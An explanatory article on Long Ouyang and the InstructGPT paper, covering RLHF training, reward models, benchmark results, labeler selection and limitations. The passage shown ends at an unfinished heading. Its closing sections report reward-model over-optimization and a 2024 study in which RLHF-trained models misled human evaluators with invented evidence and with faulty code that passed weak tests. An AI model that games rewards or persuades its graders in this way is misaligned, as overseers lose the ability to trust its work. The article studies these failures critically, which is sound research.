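# Long Ouyang and InstructGPT's case for alignment through human feedback

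## Long Ouyang and the aim of aligning a model with its user's intent

Long Ouyang is a machine-learning researcher and the first author of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. InstructGPT is a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company trained further on people's judgments of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues argued that such judgments are cheap to collect and do more to make a model useful than a hundredfold increase in its size.

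Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. Kahn (2022), in the Fortune article *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, explained why learning systems make this hard. In ordinary software, people choose the goal and write every step toward it, whereas a learning system finds its own steps, often by a logic its makers cannot follow.

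### From cognitive science to OpenAI

Stanford's computation and cognition lab, CoCoLab, lists Ouyang as a former graduate student and post-doc. Work from that period treats learning in terms of probability. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016), for instance, uses a short program to estimate how far each possible experiment would shift a scientist's beliefs about competing theories. The program then selects the experiment with the largest expected shift.

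Ouyang's solo paper, *Bayesian Inference of Regular Expressions from Human-Generated Example Strings* (2018), is closer to the later work. It is about how a computer could use a handful of examples to infer the rule a person has in mind. One participant in an earlier experiment wanted to convey "ends in s" and gave only "dogs" as a string that fits and "cat" as one that does not. Those examples also fit many other rules, such as "begins with d" or "has four or more letters". Ouyang's program scored each candidate rule by multiplying a prior, which shrinks exponentially as the rule gets longer, by a likelihood, which is higher when the rule explains the examples better.

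People worked out the intended rule from 48% of the example sets. On sets where most people succeeded, the program's ten best guesses included the rule 92% of the time. The comparison is inexact because people also considered rules the program could not express, such as "the string has to be a mammal". InstructGPT uses none of these methods, but it has the same problem, because what a person types is weak evidence of what they want.

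Ouyang worked in teams at OpenAI, and the author lists on their papers are easy to misread without the footnotes. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. A random draw among four people put Ouyang second in the author list, and Paul Christiano led the team. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, extended the work to whole novels. Jeff Wu and Ouyang contributed equally, and Christiano and Jan Leike managed the team. Ouyang is first of twenty authors on the InstructGPT paper, nine of whom are marked as primary, and Leike and Ryan Lowe were team leads. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in answers. Ouyang is fifth of that paper's seven authors and is not one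 of the three who share first credit.

Lowe recalled in Arize AI's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)* that Christiano, who then managed the alignment team, wrote the document that proposed the InstructGPT project, so the project did not begin with Ouyang, its first author. Ouyang said in the same interview that the team had already tried the method in narrower domains, and that some members thought of applying it to GPT-3 as soon as OpenAI opened the model to the public.

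*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the later paper on the image generator DALL-E 3, lists Ouyang as a co-author with Betker, Goh and others, and gives Ouyang's affiliation as OpenAI. It addresses a related complaint, that image models ignore parts of what users ask for. No first-hand page found for this account shows Ouyang's current job, and the Stanford list names later jobs for most alumni but not for Ouyang.

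Ouyang's own views are known mainly from two appearances. One is a talk for the data-labeling company Scale AI, in a video dated 9 September 2022, which Andresen wrote up that November in *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022). The other is a 48-minute conversation that also included Lowe, released as the first episode of the podcast Deep Papers, *ChatGPT and InstructGPT* (2023), and dated 18 January 2023. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), bears the names of Lowe and Leike, and the reporters who covered it that day quoted Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Their remarks are evidence of what the team thought, but only indirect evidence of what Ouyang thought.

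### What a language model learns to do

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software draws one token at random, according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The same input can therefore produce different answers.

Those probabilities come from pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage. Developers run a large body of text through the model, in GPT-3's case from the internet and from books, and adjust it so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually came next. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training pushes up the sum

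$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Every term in the sum rewards the model for predicting how existing text continues, and none includes a user or measures whether the text is true.

The user later gives the model a prompt, which is text for it to continue. A prompt can be a plain request or a "few-shot" prompt, which shows several worked examples and leaves the last one unfinished. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or toward a chosen goal. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about forty contractors, called labelers, to write example answers and rank answers from the models, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on what they produced.

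### Predicting text and helping a user

The case for InstructGPT starts from the premise that predicting the next token and helping the user are different goals. OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with four more requests, to explain the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT answered the request, beginning by saying that people went to the moon.

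GPT-3's reply is useless to the user, but it is a reasonable prediction. On a web page, a line like that could easily belong to a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise.

Ouyang and colleagues give further examples. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. Asked what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate their point but did not select among the outputs. They note that GPT-3 answers the programming question about half the time. The examples show that GPT-3 did not reliably treat a prompt as a request to carry out, but not that it lacked the knowledge to answer.

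Ouyang's account of summarizing an article fits that reading. A GPT-3 user would paste in a few articles, each followed by its summary, then the article of interest and "tldr" (short for "too long; didn't read"). This made a summary the most likely continuation. In Arize AI's transcript of the interview, Ouyang says "you can kind of trick the model into performing useful work" this way. The model could already summarize, but the user had to present the task as unfinished text to get a summary.

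Ouyang's objection to relying on better prompts, as Andresen reports it from the Scale talk, was practical. Getting the original models to behave reliably enough for a commercial product took "a surprising amount of work", and sometimes no amount was enough. The team also tested prompting. Lowe and a colleague, Diogo Almeida, each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before users' instructions, and labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 with the winning text.

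Another reply is that developers could keep the prediction goal and fine-tune the model on good answers that people have written. Stiennon and colleagues explained in 2020 why this helps less than one might hope. Training a model to imitate doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, because both are just tokens that differ from the reference text. The model also has to give some probability to every human example, including the poor ones. When it writes on its own, it continues from its own earlier words, which can lead it into situations that its training never covered.

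The InstructGPT paper opens with the claim that making a language model bigger does not inherently make it better at following a user's intent. A larger model predicts text better, but the text most likely to follow an exercise may still be another exercise, not an answer.

### What counts as the user's intent

Ouyang and colleagues aim for models that act in accordance with their users' intentions, a formulation they take from earlier work by Leike. Some intentions are explicit, such as a request for a story about a wise frog. Others are implicit. Few people who ask a question tell the model not to make anything up, but an invented answer still isn't what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues count staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or otherwise harmful text among these implicit intentions. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Sutskever likewise spoke of following operators'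 intentions, "stated and unstated".

Intent in this sense is broader than literal instruction. A prompt may contain no instruction, as when a user supplies two frog stories and leaves room for a third, or writes the first lines of a story and stops. The project's labelers had to infer what the user wanted, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear.

Intent is also narrower than much of what people mean by a good outcome. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2020 essay by the philosopher Iason Gabriel that separates instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Suppose someone tells a chatbot at three in the morning to play another round of a quiz. A program could obey the instruction by repeating the last round, but the person intended a new one, so a model aligned with intent would play a new one. The person's behavior reveals a preference for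 playing on. With a clear head they might prefer to sleep, and sleep is probably in their interest. Values raise the wider question of what the system ought to do, taking other people into account.

Ouyang and colleagues say they chose inferred intention "for simplicity" and that the choice needs more research. Gabriel himself favors looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. A drawback of the simpler choice is that in most cases their models follow an instruction even when it could lead to harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the models' greatest limitation. The word "user" is also ambiguous, since a business that builds on the model and the people who use its product can want different things. The paper gives the example of a business customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible.

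Ouyang and his co-authors make this aim concrete with three words from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A model should be *helpful*, meaning it helps the user solve the task; *honest*, meaning it does not fabricate information or mislead; and *harmless*, meaning it causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment.

Harmlessness does not fit easily within the aim of following a user's intent. Someone who asks for a fraudulent email wants it to deceive. Ouyang and his co-authors acknowledge that their criteria can conflict when a user requests something harmful. They had labelers prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

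Honesty was hard to measure because testing it would require comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and Ouyang and coauthors saw no way to read beliefs out of a "big black box". They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements are correct. For harm, they first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped that question because the answer depended too much on guesses about how somebody would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant or denigrates a protected group.

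Intent is also hard to observe. The main measure is which answer a labeler prefers, but the labelers did not write the users' prompts, so their preferences reflect guesses about what the users wanted. They had only the text of the prompt to go on, whereas Ouyang's 2018 program could have reported its uncertainty and asked the person for more examples.

OpenAI used the same standard to evaluate its next major model. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), labelers judged whether a response was what the user would have wanted, and on 5,214 prompts they preferred GPT-4's response to its predecessor's 70.2% of the time. Here too, the labelers had to guess what people they had never met wanted.

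### Why work on present models

Many alignment researchers worry about future systems more capable than any person. Ouyang and colleagues share the concern, but they chose to improve models that customers were already using. Their main reason was that applying a method to a real model lets researchers see whether it changes the model's behavior as intended. They consider this feedback loop essential for refining alignment techniques, and add that it forces them to keep pace with the rest of machine learning. They describe earlier alignment research as rather abstract, focused on theoretical results, small artificial environments, or models trained on public datasets. According to OpenAI, InstructGPT was the first time the company's alignment research had reached its product.

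Ouyang and his colleagues also expect the technique to apply to superhuman systems, because several proposals for aligning such systems include learning from human feedback. This argument is only as strong as those proposals, which the InstructGPT experiments do not test.

Ouyang and his colleagues admit that their approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. The feedback loop depends on people noticing when a model has failed. GPT-3's failures were easy to notice, as when it responded to a request to explain the moon landing with a list of school exercises. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had similarly observed that invented facts in summaries were fairly low-risk and easy to spot, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. Ouyang gave the Deep Papers hosts an example that seemed a year or two away at the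 time: a model reviews a programmer's code, and the labeler grading the review may be unable to tell whether it is any good.

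## How InstructGPT was trained, what it achieved and what it cost

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method uses people's judgments of answers to build a scoring network, then trains a language model to write answers that score highly. Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games. InstructGPT's version closely follows the one that Stiennon and colleagues used in 2020 to summarize Reddit posts.

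In that earlier project, labelers compared each model's summaries with those the posts' writers had supplied. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, 43% of the time. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their lead over the imitating models at 6.7 billion parameters. The imitating models had also learned from whatever summaries Reddit users happened to write. It would have been fairer to train them on good summaries written by labelers, spending as much on those as on the feedback, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to.

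### From demonstrations to a reward

InstructGPT's training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which GPT-3 learned to imitate labelers' answers to about 13,000 prompts. Labelers also wrote most of these prompts, because GPT-3's users rarely typed plain instructions. In 2021, OpenAI released an early model trained on such data and told people who tried it on the company's website that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Those people supplied most of the prompts for the later stages.

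Ouyang told Arize AI that the demonstrations help start the process but that RLHF does not strictly need them. A pretrained model given a few worked examples may already write acceptable answers. Lowe added that demonstrations matter most when a model is bad at a task, since ranking several poor summaries teaches it little about what a good one looks like.

Labelers next ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Ouyang compared the reward model to the score in a video game, or to a teacher. It had 6 billion parameters because training was sometimes unstable at 175 billion.

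A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking four answers yields six comparisons. In each pair, call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other $y_l$, and write $r_\theta(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training minimizes

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. $E$ is an average over the labelers' comparisons.

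If the reward model scores one answer a point above another, it predicts that a labeler will choose the higher-scoring answer with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the labeler does, the loss for that pair is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the labeler chooses the other answer, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$. The correction to the scores is also larger in the second case, because its size depends on the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler rejected, which is 0.73 rather than 0.27.

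The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

To check whether the reward model generalized to new labelers, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of it on the judgments of four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth. These versions predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose judgments they had trained on. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler would.

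The final stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. A full run covered 256,000 answers, or about eight for each prompt. The training maximizes

$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi_\phi(x)\right].$$

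Here $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started as. The first term is the reward model's score. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty lowers the reward when the model gives an answer a much higher probability than the starting model did. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, so an answer that has become a thousand times more likely loses $0.02 \times \log 1000 \approx 0.14$ points.

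Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model was trained on. For InstructGPT, labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with $\beta$ at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02.

The last term repeats the pretraining objective, raising the probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI added it, with a weight of $\gamma = 27.8$, to repair damage that the rest of the training had done to other skills.

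### Pushing too hard on the reward model

A reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and it is trained on a narrow range of answers. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could rely on it by training summarizers with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with the human ones.

Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimization, the reward model's scores kept rising, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually, labelers tended to prefer summaries with lower scores.

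One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a plea to change "this dumbass" policy. The same model wrote "stubbornly postponees" about a landlord with a broken fridge to fix and about somebody looking for a job. The summaries still conveyed roughly what the posts were about, but no labeler would have thought them well written. The reward model had learned from comparisons of fairly normal summaries, so its scores were unreliable for text this strange.

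As a remedy, OpenAI's procedure allows for collecting new comparisons on the latest model's answers and training a new reward model on them. For InstructGPT, though, most comparisons came from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning.

### What the labelers preferred

For the main test, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter baseline trained only on demonstrations. GPT-3 did worst. Adding a carefully written prompt helped, training on demonstrations helped more, and RLHF gave the best results.

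Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had the help of the prompt. They also preferred it to the yardstick model about 73% of the time. This last figure is the best measure of what rankings and reinforcement learning added, because both models had already learned from demonstrations.

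The large GPT-3 still did better than the small InstructGPT on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage. GPT-3 scored 78% and InstructGPT 55%. Labelers, by contrast, were judging answers to everyday requests, for which doing what the user asked can matter more than broad knowledge.

Another way to teach a model to follow instructions is to fine-tune it on public collections of language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues did this with GPT-3, using about a million examples from each of two collections, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public collections tend to contain tasks that a computer can grade, such as classifying text or answering questions about a passage. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended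 writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 doesn't depend on users phrasing their requests as instructions. The original test prompts could have favored InstructGPT because they came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, who naturally typed instructions. GPT-3's users had learned to write text for it to continue, such as an unfinished list of baby names. Ouyang and colleagues raised this problem and repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

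### What the training cost

The practical case for RLHF depends partly on how much computing it requires. Ouyang and colleagues measured this in petaflop/s-days, each equal to the computing done in a day by a machine performing $10^{15}$ operations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and the reinforcement-learning run took 60, which together is less than 2% of the computing used for pretraining.

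Those figures do not include the cost of human labor. Ouyang and colleagues say that collecting the data and running all the experiments cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they do not say what they paid the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues had called their own data collection expensive; it took thousands of hours of labeling for one narrow task.

In the Scale AI talk, Andresen reports, Ouyang concluded that it could make more sense to spend money on human feedback than on computing. Scale AI had supplied some of the labelers and had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The paper claims only that, for the tasks of OpenAI's customers at that time, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. RLHF was cheap only because OpenAI had already paid for a large pretrained model.

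### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the loss of ability on other tasks that comes with making a model better aligned. If the tax is high, developers have a reason to keep using the unaligned model, even if users might strongly prefer the aligned one.

Reinforcement learning without the pretraining term did lower benchmark scores. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, first without worked examples in the prompt and then with them. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic.

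| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

Mixing pretraining text into the training reversed most of the performance losses. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and matched it on SQuADv2 when the prompt included examples, but it still did worse at translation. Its score on DROP without examples hardly recovered. The model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8 on that test, which suggests that much of the loss came from learning to imitate labelers and not from reinforcement learning.

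Ouyang and colleagues tried strengthening the KL penalty, a seemingly simpler fix, to hold the 1.3-billion-parameter model closer to the original GPT-3. Even a penalty a hundred times the usual strength did not restore the lost scores, and the reward fell sharply. The pretraining term lowered labelers' ratings only slightly, but it doubled the training time. It can also bring back undesirable behavior if the pretraining text contains it.

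Ouyang and colleagues call RLHF a low-tax technique. The results with worked examples support that description fairly well, but without examples, InstructGPT's score on DROP was almost 50% lower than GPT-3's.

### Instructions that nobody had taught it to follow

People cannot supervise a model on every task, so OpenAI needed instruction-following to generalize to new kinds of requests. At least 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English and very little of it involved code, but Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs.

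Ouyang and his coauthors gave a handful of examples and did not measure how often the behavior occurs. When asked in French for a story about a frog, InstructGPT answered in French, though the story had the frog cross the Roman forum on its way to ancient Greece. When given the same request in Swedish, it wrote a story mostly in English. Its explanation of a list in a short program was not quite correct.

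GPT-3 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting, so only the habit of following instructions had to carry over. When asked whether the training method explained why this habit carried over, Ouyang was unsure. Andresen quotes Ouyang as saying, "I suspect that the generalization just comes from the diversity of different use cases" among customers. Training models on narrower and broader sets of prompts and comparing how well they follow instructions in French could test this idea, but the InstructGPT paper has no such experiment.

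InstructGPT's training did not generalize to every kind of request. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories instead of pointing out the false premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. If they are right, varied training data helps only with requests that resemble some of its examples.

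### What later laboratories kept and replaced

Later training methods have kept much of this procedure but changed the source of the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used variant, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the RLHF objective with the reward model replaced, and calls it an improvement because it needs no human feedback. That is an advantage where a program can recognize a right answer, but no such check exists for a story, and open-ended writing was customers' most common use of InstructGPT.

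For work of that kind, some developers now write rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer should meet. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and the training software combines the judgments into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes the drawback that training then depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Rubrics put part of the standard in writing, whereas InstructGPT's reward model had to learn it from labelers' rankings.

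The Chinese company DeepSeek uses both kinds of reward. According to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trains specialist models for different domains. It fine-tunes each one and then applies reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI did in 2022, but with a newer algorithm, GRPO, instead of PPO. It then uses on-policy distillation to train the final model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the final model generates.

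DeepSeek uses simple rules or test cases where answers are easy to check. For harder tasks, it has stopped using a reward model that returns only a number. Instead, the model being trained judges answers itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this works better and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, whereas InstructGPT needed rankings on 33,000 prompts.

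A model that grades output like its own can still reward the wrong thing, as the reward model did with the Reddit summaries. With fewer human judgments, developers also have fewer chances to notice the error.

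## Whether human approval is the right target

RLHF trains a model to write answers that people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues wanted it to make the model honest and harmless too, which assumes that labelers can recognize those qualities and will reward them. Their tests support this assumption fairly well for truthfulness, weakly for toxicity and not at all for bias.

### Truthfulness

One test used customers' "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing an article, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Made-up information appeared in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

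InstructGPT invented facts less often than GPT-3, but the improvement seems to come from the demonstrations rather than from training on approval. In its announcement, OpenAI pooled models of all sizes and reported rates of invented facts of 41% for GPT-3, 17% for InstructGPT and 8% for models trained on demonstrations alone. Length may explain part of the gap between 17% and 8%. The demonstrations that labelers wrote for their own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and a short answer leaves less room for invention. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers overall, even though it invented facts more often than the models trained only on demonstrations.

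The other test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In their results section, they call the improvement "small but significant".

The paper's description of InstructGPT's gains on TruthfulQA as "small but significant" rests on human ratings. The paper also describes a larger gain, which matches the scores in OpenAI's announcement, where they rose from 22% to 41%. TruthfulQA's usual scores come from models trained to judge the answers, and the paper's acknowledgements thank two of the test's creators, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, for pointing out that these automatic scores overstated the gains. "Small but significant" is therefore the safer summary, though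 it does not hold for the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

A model can also score well on truth by saying very little. In one version of the test, models were instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. Automatic scoring rated 85% of the answers from the largest model trained only on demonstrations as true, but only 21% as both true and informative.

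### Toxicity and bias

To test for toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue 5,000 sentence openings, many of them offensive, and scored the results with an automatic detector called Perspective. They report that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for polite, respectful text. In the table of toxicity scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, the drop is closer to 16%.

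| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. This advantage disappeared without that request, and labelers who rated a sample of the outputs found the same. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Training had made it better at producing whatever tone the user requested, which follows the user's intent but does not make a model harmless.

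The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the mechanic who finished a repair is "he" or "she". If a model gives the two versions probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, its score is the entropy

$$H = -P_1 \log_2 P_1 - P_2 \log_2 P_2.$$

An even split between the two sentences in a pair scores 1, an 80–20 split scores about 0.72, and lower scores count as more bias. On the pairs about gender and occupation, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737, so training had barely changed the score. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.696 while GPT-3's rose to 0.796. But the measure is crude, because it shows how strongly a model favors one sentence and not whether that sentence is the stereotyped one. A model that always chose "she" for the mechanic would score zero, the same as a model that always chose "he".

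### What the labelers had instructions to reward

Labelers put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so these results are not a clean test of what approval can achieve. Ouyang and colleagues say the second ordering reflects what they care about, but they did not train on it because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. Different applications can tolerate different levels of risk, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests. The experiments therefore show how truthful and harmless the model became when labelers put helpfulness first, but not what it could have learned if they had prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness in training.

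InstructGPT can also fail in subtler ways, such as hedging on a question that has a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the density of the cannonball, and finally suggested outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The pumpkin would probably be in pieces. GPT-3's answer was still far worse, since it described the pumpkin as a strong magnet.

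Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Labelers may then have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to favor them too. Andresen reports that Ouyang also mentioned inappropriate hedging in the Scale AI talk, along with trouble handling yes-or-no questions.

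When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that there was no clear answer. It added that "some experts" believed eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, but that no hard scientific evidence supported any of the theories. The guidelines for the final evaluations discourage this kind of reply. Under them, a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise rather than answer that "it's not totally clear". A labeler can easily recognize that an answer sounds cautious, but has to know something about the subject to judge whether the caution is warranted.

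### Whose approval it is

About forty contractors supplied the human approval used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI found them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, and selected them partly for how often they ranked answers the way its researchers did. Of the nineteen who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

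Even this small, selected group agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had one person judge each comparison, so the data rarely show where labelers would have disagreed. OpenAI acknowledged that the average labeler's preferences can be the wrong target. When a text mainly affects a minority group, for example, that group's preferences should carry more weight.

OpenAI's researchers and customers also shaped the result. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees.

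Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT had only learned the tastes of the people who trained it. They hired new labelers without a screening test, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. This is good evidence that the model did not overfit to the original forty people, but because the new labelers came from the same two suppliers, it is weak evidence about what anyone else would prefer.

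Ouyang and his colleagues answer the wider objection by keeping their claim narrow. They set out to show that RLHF can align a model with one specific group of people for one specific application, and they do not claim that their labelers, researchers or customers are the right group. They add that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. They suggest, as one option, training models that can represent different groups, although a model that suits one group may still affect people outside it.

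This answers the charge that the paper treats the preferences of forty contractors as those of humanity. It does less to justify how OpenAI used the results, because the company made InstructGPT the default model for all its customers. Lowe returned to the problem in the interview with Arize AI, saying that OpenAI did not want to become "the moral dictator" of correct values and that research should move beyond the average labeler's preferences.

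According to the Longterm Wiki, OpenAI has since surveyed over a thousand people around the world about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with it. OpenAI turned their disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside, so the final decision remained with the company.

### Answers that only seem good

Even a perfectly representative group of labelers could judge answers only by what they could see. In the joint interview with Ouyang, Lowe told Arize AI that if a system optimizes for high rankings from people, "what you're literally optimizing is producing outputs that sound good to humans". More powerful models might find tricky ways to score well with answers nobody wants, though Lowe did not think models had reached that point.

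In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found the effect in small models under fairly ordinary training. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

For the reading task, they trained the model against reward models built from human judgments. For the coding task they had too few human judgments, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model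 before or after RLHF.

Correctness barely improved, but people's approval did. The table shows the rise in approval and how often people accepted answers that were wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
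| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included invented evidence that people found more convincing. In one case, a model's output contained made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The faulty programs became harder to read, and many passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become lazy.

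The study is limited because its models had only 7 billion parameters, its evaluators had limited time, and its coding reward only simulated human judgment. InstructGPT's customers also mostly wanted writing and brainstorming, where a reader can often tell whether the answer is useful. But the results weaken the main evidence for InstructGPT on harder tasks. If people judge both the training answers and the final ones, a higher preference rate could mean that the model improved or that its mistakes became more persuasive.

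### Why approval can reward agreement

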